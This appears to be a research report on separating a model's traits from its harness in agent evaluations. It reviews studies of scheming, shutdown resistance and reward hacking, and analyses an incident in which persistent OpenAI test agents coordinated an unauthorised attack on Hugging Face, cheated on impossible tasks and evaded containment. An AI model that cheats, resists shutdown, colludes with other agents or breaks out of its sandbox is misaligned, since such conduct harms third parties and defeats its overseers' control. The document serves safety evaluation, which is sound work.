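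The models schemed in 22% to 32% of runs when none of the four factors was present. Pressure alone added 2 to 8.5 percentage points. A long-term goal alone raised the rates to between 74% and 81%.

Ruan and colleagues count the runs with a goal but no hint as evidence of propensity. But the system prompt supplies the goal, so these agents are much like prompted model organisms. The large increase shows how readily the models adopt a conflicting goal when given one. The runs with no added factors are better evidence of what the models do unasked.

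The guided runs don't give an upper limit on scheming, even though they test capability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet schemed in 75.7% of runs with a goal alone, 63.1% with a light hint, and 68.7% with detailed hints. For OpenAI's o1, the rates were 74.4%, 70.9%, and 98.0%. Both models received the same kinds of guidance, so the difference comes from the models, at least in this harness.

The absolute rates are less reliable. Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one model had schemed in it when given a goal and a light hint, and they warn against treating the rates as estimates for real deployments. The models are also old, and GPT-4o simulated the results of the external tools. Human reviewers rated the scenarios' solvability at only 2.70 out of 4, so some agents may have had no honest way to finish.

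The language model that judged the runs is also a problem. Compared with human labels, its accuracy and precision were both 83.03%, and its recall was 100%. With perfect recall, accuracy would be higher than precision if the judge had correctly cleared even one run, so the equal figures imply that it labelled every run in the validation sample as scheming, including the 17% or so that humans considered innocent. The rates of 22% to 32% could therefore include many false alarms. The jump to over 74% is harder to explain that way, although the judge was also given the prompt and may have been influenced by the goal in it.

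### The shutdown dispute

An earlier propensity claim became doubtful when other researchers changed the instructions. In 2025 Palisade Research reported in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* that some models sabotaged a script that was about to switch them off. The models were solving a series of maths problems when they saw a notice that requesting the next problem would shut down their machine. One possible explanation was a drive to survive, which would be a property of the model.

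Google DeepMind researchers replied in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* that the models had received two conflicting instructions. In a similar environment, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately with the shutdown in 7% of 1,000 runs when the user's message did not mention it. The rate was 84% when the user told the model to allow a shutdown, and 100% when the user added that this took priority over the task. Runs in which the model first tried to save its answers counted as non-compliance. Gemini also complied every time when the notice said a newer model would replace it, and when the shutdown came after the maths was finished. The researchers could not rule out a weak preference for survival, but concluded that this environment provides little evidence of one.

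The wording of the instructions doesn't fully explain shutdown resistance, however. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) extended Palisade's work to 13 models and over 100,000 trials. It confirmed that wording matters, but found that some models still interfered with the shutdown up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that one instruction to comply reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. This is good evidence that Grok 4 resists shutdown more than GPT-5 under that instruction, but not that either model wants to survive.

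Readers of the DeepMind post disagreed about how much the distinction matters. Some worried much less about a goal that a model takes from its prompt than about one it carries across contexts, because a developer can override the prompted goal with a sentence. Others replied that an agent is about as dangerous if it concludes anew in every session that a shutdown would stop it from finishing its task, and that nobody can write a sentence for every such case. One commenter proposed testing a conflict between shutdown and a drive created by fine-tuning, which would require training a model organism.

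Other propensities seem to depend less on the setup. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and counts how often agents take them. Moving GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from their native harnesses to OpenCode almost certainly changed their rates by less than 15 percentage points. A change within that range could still be meaningful, but its direction differed between the two models. In a separate comparison of 552 matched pairs, a prompt about the validity of the results reduced reward hacking only from 61% to 56%. A tendency that changes this little is more likely to be a property of the model than one that a single sentence can remove.

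### When a trait appears only in a stripped-down harness

Suppose the stubborn organism misuses the emergency option in a minimal harness but never in any product a developer sells. A company that runs one of those products unchanged may be right to ignore the trait, but it may still matter in other settings.

The trait may matter more if the product merely blocks it. An agent that keeps requesting an emergency merge and being refused has the same tendency as before, and the next version of the product may not block the request. The evaluator should therefore count attempts as well as successful violations. A cue in the product can also suppress the behaviour. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) trained models only in sessions marked as monitored, with rewards that favoured following the policy, and reports that such training can amplify behaviour that depends on oversight. A clean result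 in a harness that announces monitoring is weak evidence of how the model will behave in one that doesn't.

Researchers also build many model organisms to test tools for finding hidden traits. For that purpose, the trait needs to be in the weights but doesn't need to cause harm in any current product. The objection does limit what researchers can claim about risk. The trait should appear in at least one harness that people could plausibly use before anyone treats the organism as a warning about deployed agents. The control should also behave well in the minimal harness. If the control is stubborn there too, the cause may be something the harness lacks, such as a record of the rule.

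### The missing experiment on trained persistence

No published study appears to have trained persistence into a model and then compared it with a matched control in several harnesses. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues compared models before and after training but used no harness. Khursheed and colleagues tested with and without tools, but the trait they studied was cheating, not persistence. Lee and colleagues varied the harness but included no models trained for long runs.

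Such a study could start from one open model and use blocked tasks like the merge. The researchers would reward some copies for continuing after the block and others for reporting it, and leave the base model unchanged. Each recipe would need several training runs. They would then test every model with and without re-prompts, both in the training harness and in one that none of the copies had seen. As in ImpasseBench, they would need to include temporary faults and score rule-breaking separately from further calls.

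If the organisms outlasted both the controls and the base model in the unfamiliar harness, with no re-prompts, that would be good evidence of persistence in the weights. If they did so only in the harness they trained in, the training would still have had an effect, but researchers would have to specify that harness when claiming persistence. If they differed from the controls only when re-prompted, the training would have made them more responsive to re-prompting but not persistent on their own.

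## Finding the cause of a real incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of these agents ran on a model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, which makes the incident an obvious place to look for the effects of that training. However, the incident wasn't an experiment and had no matched control for the persistent model, so investigators had to look for the cause in whatever runs existed.

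### The agents and their task

OpenAI's technical report on the incident names two models. One was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents, and did not intend to release. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model of comparable scale.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. In each task, the agent is given a flaw in a piece of software and must use it to retrieve a secret string. The instructions ruled out other methods. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it left out its production system prompts, the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber work, and auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions.

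Each agent was supposed to have no access to the internet or to other agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

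### What OpenAI attributes to training, tasks and communication

OpenAI blames the incident on "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistence over long runs, and messages from other agents that drew agents away from their goal.

OpenAI's account of training gives two separate explanations. The first is that the models were persistent. They rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task, and the longer they worked, the more often they turned to methods outside the rules. The second is that training had rewarded such methods. In one training task, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular update time, but the site had no setting for it. The agent gave itself administrator rights, changed the time and earned the reward. When OpenAI reviewed its records, it found that cheating had increased over the training runs behind the persistent model, and that out-of-scope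 probing of infrastructure had increased over at least one of them.

A model could be persistent without having learned to cheat, so the two explanations call for different remedies. OpenAI holds that persistence can amplify misalignment, which implies that the misalignment also has another source.

The upward trends suggest that training changed the weights, but the training environment was changing too. Agents in training had been leaving notes for one another on a shared service since May, so later agents had more to find and more help using what they found. Some of the increase could have occurred even if the weights had stayed the same.

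The evidence about impossible tasks is stronger. No model had ever solved 198 of OpenAI's 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47.$$

This ratio compares tasks within the same benchmark, so differences between models probably explain little of it. But an agent with an impossible task may run until its budget is gone instead of stopping at a solution, so the ratio combines the effects of being blocked and of running longer. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board at higher reasoning effort, which is a harness setting.

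ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks can't be solved in the intended way, but only 22% had not been solved by any model. One possible reason for the gap is that agents cheated on some of the tasks. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its answer, so it could have counted those tasks as solved.

OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and believes this made them more likely to look for collaborators even without the tool. In its training records, it found rare cases of agents using improvised channels, and training then reinforced this behaviour. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. The shared service made communication possible, but training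 may have made agents more inclined to use it.

### What the outside investigators could establish

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning. They could establish much of what the agents did and what reasons they gave. The agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The reasons it gave, the impossible task and the other agents' behaviour, may not be the real causes.

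The timing is better evidence that messages influenced the agents. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack before one agent confirmed that a first step worked, and over 90% took part soon afterwards. The weights did not change in those few hours. But the confirmation gave the agents a working method as well as social pressure, and the jump doesn't show which had more influence.

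In an analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 were seeking information about the scorer, 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 were trying to help other agents (an agent could have several motives). Most therefore seem to have joined because the attack looked useful for passing a test they could not pass honestly. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications in detail, and they relied for most of their analysis on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They acknowledge that they might not have noticed if Sol had misled them.

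The agents almost never considered alerting a person, and none tried to. One agent that considered it noted that there was no user to notify. The harness may partly explain why the agents didn't alert anyone, but an agent disposed to cheat would also probably not report it.

The investigation could not establish how training had produced the behaviour, because that question was outside its agreed scope and OpenAI redacted some details of how it had trained and used the persistent model. The investigators also could not run the model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

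The choice of transcripts also limits what anyone can conclude. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, but the main set of transcripts covers only those that interacted with the message board. To find out why some agents looked for a way to cheat and others didn't, the investigators would also have needed transcripts from agents that never found the board.

The margins of error in an ordinary evaluation assume that one run doesn't affect another. In this incident, a single message could change what hundreds of agents did next, so for some purposes the 700 attackers are closer to one observation than to 700.

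### Comparing the persistent model with GPT-5.6 Sol

Wijk and colleagues estimate that the persistent model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack and Sol for about 5%. Comparing how likely each model was to attack would also require knowing how many agents of each OpenAI had launched, and the published reports don't give those numbers.

Of the transcripts from agents that reached the board, 1,074 came from the persistent model and 122 from Sol. If 95% of the 700 attackers ran on the persistent model, about 665 of its agents joined the attack, or 62% of those that reached the board. The other 35 attackers would be 29% of the Sol agents that reached it. The persistent model's agents would then have been about twice as likely as Sol's to join the attack once they had found the board.

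Even this difference may not come from the weights. Agents could join the attack only if they were still running when it began, and their start times and budgets varied. If Sol's agents tended to finish earlier or have smaller budgets, fewer of them would have had the chance to join. The percentages are also rough because they combine several rounded figures.

Sol's participation shows that a model can join such an attack without the persistent model's training, but not that Sol would have started one. According to OpenAI, the persistent model's agents set up the July message board and developed most of the attack, while Sol's agents used some of the methods and credentials others had found. On 19 July, agents running on a third internal model gained access to OpenAI's own systems using material earlier agents had left behind. In both cases, the persistent model's agents had changed the environment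 that the other models encountered.

Earlier evidence also comes from outside cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI saw failures that its existing evaluations had missed, paused access, and restored it in limited form after adding new tests and monitoring. The model may not be the one behind the Hugging Face attack, but the episode suggests that long-running models can cause trouble in more ordinary work too. It doesn't show that they are more willing to break rules, because, as OpenAI points out, persistence also gives a model more opportunities to do something unwanted.

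### Sorting the evidence

The table groups the evidence by the part of the system it concerns. Other agents count as part of the environment because each agent encounters the others' messages there.

| Possible cause | Main evidence | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Model: trained persistence | The persistent model supplied about 95% of the attackers | Unknown numbers of agents launched; different budgets and start times |
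| Model: rewarded cheating | Cheating and probing increased during training | Shared notes and tools accumulated over the same period |
| Harness: large budgets | Agents joined the board more often at higher reasoning effort | Longer runs create more opportunities, even with no change in willingness |
| Harness: missing safeguards | OpenAI's production harness greatly reduced attacks on infrastructure in a later test | The system prompt changed along with the rest of the harness |
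| Environment: impossible tasks | Unsolved tasks made up 93% of those discussed | Agents with unsolved tasks also ran for longer |
| Environment: other agents | Participation jumped after one agent's discovery | The same message supplied a working method |

The production harness test is the closest thing to a control run. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how often a model compromises out-of-scope infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. In preliminary experiments, the production Codex harness and its system prompt could cut the rate to less than 1% of what it was with the lightweight prompts that OpenAI uses for research models. An effect that large is hard to dismiss, but OpenAI doesn't identify the model it tested. The production prompt also encourages agents to stay within bounds, so the reduction may come mostly from a few sentences in the prompt.

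The result also doesn't clear the model, because even a low rate can matter when there are many agents. If each run has a 0.1% chance of breaking out, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent runs does so is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

In July, one agent's discovery drew in hundreds of others, so the rate per run greatly understates the risk from a large batch of communicating agents.

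### Repairing containment without settling the cause

OpenAI began containing the agents before it knew why they had acted. On 20 July it stopped the ExploitGym runs and cut off their network access. Cutting off access stops an agent whether it is persisting too long at a task, misled by other agents or trying to escape an impossible task.

Later repairs worked on the same principle. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI now trains its frontier models on a stored copy of the web, without internet access, and lets agents communicate only with authorised agents. A model found a way out of the first version of this arrangement on 20 September, and OpenAI paused frontier training until 1 October to strengthen the barriers, according to the company's statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). OpenAI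 could find and close the gap without first deciding whether the model's training, its task or its harness had caused the attempt.

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the persistent model and its derivatives by 25 July, a reasonable precaution while the cause was unknown. But a lasting decision about what to retrain or withhold depends on the cause. If persistence training was responsible, other models trained the same way are suspect too. If rewards for cheating were responsible, OpenAI could correct the rewards and might be able to keep the persistence. If the main cause was an impossible task with no acceptable way to stop, retraining this model might achieve little, and a different model could fail in the same situation.

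Some evidence supports the last possibility. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among its explanations. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors studied the scoring and concluded that an agent that admitted failure got the same failing grade as one caught cheating. Cheating therefore couldn't lower the grade of an agent that was unable to solve its task. Knox thinks this probably contributed to the behaviour, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian summary of a Fortune article.

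The same summary describes an Anthropic experiment that suggests training is a possible cause. As in the reward-hacking studies described earlier, a model rewarded for using loopholes became more willing to break rules elsewhere. In a cybersecurity exercise, it attacked systems outside its assignment to get the right answers. The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can lead to similar behaviour, but not that it did so at OpenAI.

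OpenAI has also changed its own description of the incident. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first treated it mainly as a security problem, but now attributes the intrusion to "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". This explanation involves both the models and the tasks, without settling how much each contributed. OpenAI plans to address many of the suspected causes at once, through measures including better reward models, more training for work with other agents, and tests of models that it uses only internally. This is sensible when the cause is uncertain, but if the next model behaves well, it will be hard to tell which change was responsible.

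### Reruns that would separate the explanations

OpenAI kept the persistent model's weights in restricted storage, so it could still run the missing comparisons. It would need to run them in a sealed copy of the evaluation with simulated outside systems, and record failed attempts as well as successful ones.

OpenAI could test the effect of persistence training by running the model and a matched control with the same budget and no contact with other agents. Running Sol under the same conditions would give a fairer comparison of the two models in the incident. Comparing attacks at the same point in each run would help show whether the persistent model was more willing to break the rules or only ran for longer.

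OpenAI could check whether training made the model itself more likely to cheat by testing saved versions from different stages of training on the same tasks, with no notes left by earlier agents. A growing message board could not explain a rise in cheating under those conditions.

To separate the effect of impossible tasks from the effect of long runs, the evaluator could pair each impossible task with a version in which the intended flaw works but takes a long time to exploit, and compare the agents while both are still working. Some runs should also give the agent a tool for reporting that a task is impossible, and score an honest report higher than cheating. If attacks nearly disappeared when agents had that tool, fixing the evaluation would be more urgent than retraining the model.

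The effect of messages from other agents is harder to test because live agents influence one another. A scripted message board would solve this, since each agent would see the same posts and could not affect anyone else's run. One version of the board could contain a working method without encouragement, another could contain encouragement without a method, and a third could contain only harmless chatter. The production system prompt and auto-review also need separate tests, since OpenAI has so far reported the effect of the prompt only together with the rest of the harness.

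OpenAI attributes the incident to several causes acting together, and a crossed design would show how they combine. Two models, two kinds of task, two message boards and two harnesses make 16 combinations. At 100 runs each, the experiment would take 1,600 runs, far fewer than OpenAI launched in July. If OpenAI is right, attacks should be common when the persistent model has an impossible task and messages from other agents, and much rarer when any one of these is missing. If the persistent model attacks nearly as often on solvable tasks with an empty message board, the case for retraining it is much stronger.

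## Turning results into a deployment judgement and a report

Before a release, an evaluator uses measured violation rates to estimate the harm people should expect. If an agent will run in only one harness, the evaluator should use the rate measured in that harness. But most models run in several, so the evaluator has to combine the rates or choose between them.

### Weighting each harness by its use

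Suppose one model will do merges in three harnesses. Harness A stops at the first report of a block. Harness B adds a completion instruction, and harness C adds re-prompts as well. In tests where an approval is missing, the agent misuses the emergency option in 1% of runs in A, 4% in B and 30% in C. The overall rate is

$$P = \sum_h q(h)\, p(m, h),$$

where $q(h)$ is the share of blocked runs that take place in harness $h$. The table works this out for two invented patterns of use:

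| | Violation rate | First pattern: share of runs | Adds to the overall rate | Second pattern: share of runs | Adds to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness A | 1% | 70% | 0.7 points | 40% | 0.4 points |
| Harness B | 4% | 25% | 1.0 points | 40% | 1.6 points |
| Harness C | 30% | 5% | 1.5 points | 20% | 6.0 points |
| Overall | | | 3.2% | | 8.0% |

The overall violation rate is two and a half times as high under the second pattern, though the model and all three harnesses are the same. In the first pattern, harness C accounts for 5% of the runs but 47% of the violations. A marketing campaign for overnight agents could therefore raise the risk as much as a worse model would, by changing which harnesses people use.

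The shares must be of blocked runs. Shares of customers can mislead, because a few customers who leave agents running all night may produce most of the blocked runs. The 3.2% is a rate per blocked run, not per ordinary task, because every test task contained a block. If 2% of ordinary tasks are blocked, 10,000 tasks a day would produce 200 blocked runs and about six violations under the first pattern, or 16 under the second.

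With 100 test runs per harness, the margin of error on the 3.2% is about 1.7 points. More runs in C would do little to reduce that margin, because C has so little weight. To estimate the overall rate most precisely from a fixed number of runs, the evaluator should put about half in A, a third in B and the rest in C. Under the second pattern, C should get the largest share.

The share of runs in each harness can also determine which model is safer. Suppose a company splits its agent runs between OpenClaw and Nanobot, two of the harnesses that Bai and colleagues tested. At the attack rates they measured, GLM-5.2 would be safer than MiniMax M3 only if more than about 62% of the runs were in Nanobot.

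### Considering severity separately

A violation rate gives every violation equal weight, but the same violation can do more damage in one harness than in another. If a person is watching harness A, they may undo a bad merge within minutes, while one in harness C might go unnoticed until morning. Suppose a violation costs $200 in A, $1,000 in B and $5,000 in C. The expected cost per blocked run is then about $86 under the first pattern of use and $317 under the second. That is 3.7 times the cost, though the violation rate is only 2.5 times as high.

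The report should still give the rates and the costs separately. The rates come from an experiment, but the costs are usually guesses, and a reader who disagrees with them should be able to redo the calculation.

A harness that reduces the number of failures can also make them longer-lasting. GLM-5.2 carried out the attacker's aim about half as often in Nanobot as in Hermes Agent. But Bai and colleagues also measured "persistence", which here means not continuing after an obstacle but how often the attacker's influence entered something durable, such as the agent's memory or configuration, and stayed effective after the run. That happened in 18.8% of runs in Nanobot and 4.0% in Hermes Agent. A company might choose Nanobot if it mainly fears a single bad action, or Hermes Agent if it fears lasting contamination.

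### When to use the worst plausible harness

A weighted average of risk across harnesses requires knowing each harness's share of use, and sometimes nobody does. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model in any harness, and the developer can neither see how people use it nor withdraw it. A developer that sells access through an API has more information, but customers who build their own harnesses can change them quickly. In both cases, current shares are a poor basis for predicting next year's risk.

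Averages also hide rare, severe harms. Suppose only one blocked run in 1,000 uses a harness with a 30% violation rate. That harness adds just 0.03 percentage points to the average, which would be lost in rounding, but it would still produce 300 violations across a million blocked runs. The company could probably tolerate these if they were bad merges, but not if each one deleted a hospital's records.

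For these cases, the evaluator should report the highest rate among the harnesses people could plausibly use. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* applies similar reasoning to evaluations of dangerous abilities. It calls for testing models at the upper limit of their abilities, which can depend on careful prompts and external tools, to avoid underestimating them.

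The reasoning applies to propensities only with a limit on which harnesses count as plausible. An evaluator could always get a higher violation rate by telling the agent to ignore approvals, but that would test whether the model obeys a bad instruction. A reasonable limit is to include any harness that a developer might build to get ordinary work done. Completion instructions qualify because OpenAI's guides have recommended them, and re-prompts qualify because they can improve results on hard problems. If the worry is deliberate misuse, the limit should be wider.

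The highest of several measured rates usually overstates that harness's true rate, because chance helped make it the highest. If ten harnesses all have a true rate of 5% and each gets 100 runs, the highest measured rate will typically be 8% or 9%. The evaluator should therefore rerun the harness with the highest measured rate and report the rate from the new runs alone.

Developers may object that this standard would block a useful model because of a configuration that hardly anyone uses. If the model is closed, they can restrict that configuration instead, for instance by refusing to run unattended agents with permission to use emergency options. They can't do this with open weights, so the worst plausible harness should count for more in the decision to release them.

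### Which changes call for a new test

If only the shares change, the evaluator can recalculate the overall rate without running anything. New runs are necessary when the model or harness changes in a way that could affect what an agent does after a block:

- a new model version, or new settings such as the reasoning effort
- new or reworded completion instructions, re-prompts or retry rules
- the addition or removal of a way to stop, ask a question or report a block
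- new tools or wider permissions, especially emergency options
- larger budgets for steps, tokens or time
- context handling that might drop a rule
- the removal of an approval prompt or a monitor
- contact with other agents

Few companies will repeat a full evaluation after every edit to a prompt, but a small screening test can catch large changes. Suppose the old violation rate was 2%, and the company runs 20 blocked tasks after each edit and investigates if at least three contain a violation. This test will catch a jump to 30% about 96% of the time and raise a false alarm less than 1% of the time. But if the rate has only doubled to 4%, the test will miss the change about 96% of the time. Small increases could accumulate over many edits, so the company also needs full evaluations at regular intervals.

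A harness can also change without anyone deciding to change it. In all three harnesses that Bai and colleagues tested, agents were most vulnerable when setting up the harness itself, because an attacker could alter security settings during authorised work. The operator should therefore have software compare the running configuration with the tested one.

Faults in the test harness are another reason to repeat a test, and evaluators may discover them only months later. A commentary in SC Media describes a test of an OpenAI model by the evaluation firm Irregular. The model was told it had no internet access, but it did. A fictional target's name matched a real domain, and the model attacked the real site, apparently believing it was still in the exercise. That run shows a dangerous failure of containment, but it is weak evidence that the model would knowingly attack an outsider.

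The commentary recommends keeping a dated record of the harness version, network policy and safeguards in force for every run, so that the evaluator can identify which past results a fault affects. It also argues that an evaluator should have to notify every customer whose runs used the faulty setup, even if the evaluator found the fault during someone else's test.

### What operators, developers and outside evaluators can claim

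A company that operates a product controls the product's harness, permissions and environment. It can test the exact configuration it runs and check the result against its own logs, so it has the best evidence for a claim about that deployment. It can't say much about how the model behaves in other products. It usually can't inspect the weights, and the provider may replace the model under the same name unless the company can pin a version.

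Model developers are in the best position to claim that training produced a trait, because they have the weights and the earlier versions from training and can build the matched controls. They can also test a model in several harnesses before release. They are less able to estimate the shares of use. They can observe their own products and some of their API traffic, but they may not be able to tell from separate requests whether a person or a loop sent the last message.

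An outside evaluator can run models from different companies in the same harnesses, so it is the natural source for comparisons. It also has less reason to choose a harness that favors one model. But it rarely has the control models needed to support a claim about training, and it has to rely on others for data on how much each harness is used. An average over its own harnesses describes only its test, not use across the market.

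### What the EU Code asks for

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) deals with several of these problems. It applies only to the few providers whose models could pose a "systemic risk", a legal term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. An unapproved merge would not be a systemic risk, but the chapter's specified risks include loss of control, and an agent that continues past a safety check could contribute to that.

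Companies don't have to sign the Code of Practice, but those that follow it are presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act, explains CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The chapter covers models, not AI systems, but its signatories agree that risk assessment should include the foreseeable system architecture, other software and computing resources. It also defines "model" more broadly than the weights. Versions with different tools count as the same model, and the model's risk comes from all its versions taken together, including the most advanced, the widely used and those with few or no safeguards. In a company's filing to regulators, "the model" may therefore mean what this text calls an agent system.

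Signatories must use state-of-the-art methods to bring out a model's capabilities and propensities in their evaluations. At a minimum, they must match what relevant misusers could do and the expected use context, "e.g. equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access". Expected use covers systems that anyone plans or is considering for the model, as well as existing systems that use similar models, if the signatory knows of them and can't rule out a similar use.

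So a signatory can't rely on a bare test loop if it expects customers to run long unattended agents. But the condition about knowledge gives a developer some reason not to ask how customers run its models, since it doesn't have to match systems it doesn't know about. The Code also has no rule for weighting harnesses. It requires an estimate of the probability and severity of harm, which can be as rough as "unlikely" and "high".

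The Code defines elicitation as work to "systematically enhance" both capabilities and propensities to measure their full range. That makes sense for a capability. For a propensity such as persistence, it could mean adding re-prompts until the agent breaks a rule. The resulting rate would show how the model behaves under the worst harness, not how it usually behaves.

Other parts of the chapter support isolating causes. Its examples of good practice include controlling for confounds, varying individual parts of an evaluation and documenting how the test differs from the real world. It also lists model organisms among the methods signatories can use.

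Before release, a signatory gives the EU's AI Office a Model Report. The report must include the system prompt, an account of how the signatory elicited the behaviour it measured, the foreseeable conditions under which its safety argument would fail, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If the violation rate is 3.2%, five random runs have only a 15% chance of including a violation, so the samples are a poor check on the rate. However, five complete transcripts would probably show whether the harness re-prompted the model. That could be useful because the chapter mentions scaffolding, tools and computing resources but not stop rules, retries or re-prompts.

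Signatories must update the report when new tools, more computing power at run time or changed integrations undermine the safety argument. These conditions overlap with the triggers above, though a reworded completion instruction could easily go unnoticed. The public may see much less than the full report, since the European Commission requires only a summary with high-level descriptions, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

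### Naming the harness in a system card

Most outsiders learn about a model's tests from its system card, the developer's published account of the model's abilities and risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers reported with the Code's elicitation requirements. The models it covers, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer recent. Its entries include flexible token limits in cyber tests and "pass@5" results in tests related to weapons of mass destruction.

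Pass@5 counts a task as successful if at least one of five attempts succeeds. This is reasonable for a dangerous ability, since a misuser can try five times, but a reader who mistook it for a per-run rate would be badly misled. An agent that breaks a rule in 30% of independent runs would break it at least once in five runs 83% of the time. A card should state whether it reports pass@5 or the per-run rate.

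The report should also name both the model and the harness, which developers and evaluators don't always do. METR did so when it reported GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, but OpenAI named only the harness when it reported how far production Codex reduced attacks. People outside the company therefore can't tell which agent system that result applies to.

Suppose a developer writes in a card, "The model bypassed required approvals in 3.2% of tests." A reader would reasonably take this as a fact about the model. A more accurate version would say, "In 100 blocked merges per harness, the agent used the emergency option once when the harness stopped at the first report, 4 times with a completion instruction, and 30 times with both a completion instruction and re-prompts. Weighted by our estimate of how often customers use each harness, the rate is 3.2%. We have not tested harnesses that customers build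 themselves." The card should also link to the full settings.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

The table lists the minimum evidence needed for each kind of claim, with an example of a sentence that evidence would support. The figures are invented.

| Claim | Least evidence | Sentence it permits |
|---|---|---|
| A deployed product carries a certain risk | Enough runs of the production configuration, on tasks like those it will meet | "This agent, in this configuration, misused the emergency option in 30 of 100 blocked merges." |
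| A model carries a certain risk across known harnesses | A rate for each harness, its share of blocked runs, and a separate estimate of severity | "With current use, about 3.2% of blocked merges would break the rule." |
| A model is dangerous in a plausible harness | Tests in several plausible harnesses, then new runs in the worst | "In the worst of six harnesses, the agent broke the rule in 30% of new runs." |
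| A harness component adds violations | The same model and tasks, with only that component switched on and off | "Adding re-prompts raised this model's rate from 4% to 30% in this harness." |
| One model breaks a rule more often than another | Both models in several harnesses that differ in how they urge and stop agents, with the same order in each beyond chance | "Model A broke this rule more often than model B in all six harnesses." |
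| A model tends to break a rule | A substantial rate in every one of several varied harnesses, including some without urging | "The model broke this rule in at least 12% of runs in each harness, with or without re-prompts." |
| Training produced a trait | The base model, a matched control and several training runs, all in the same harness and environment | "Without re-prompts, models with this training broke the rule 15 points more often than the controls." |
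| A particular factor caused an incident | Reruns that change that factor and hold the rest fixed | "In reruns, attacks fell from 40% to 5% when agents could report an impossible task." |
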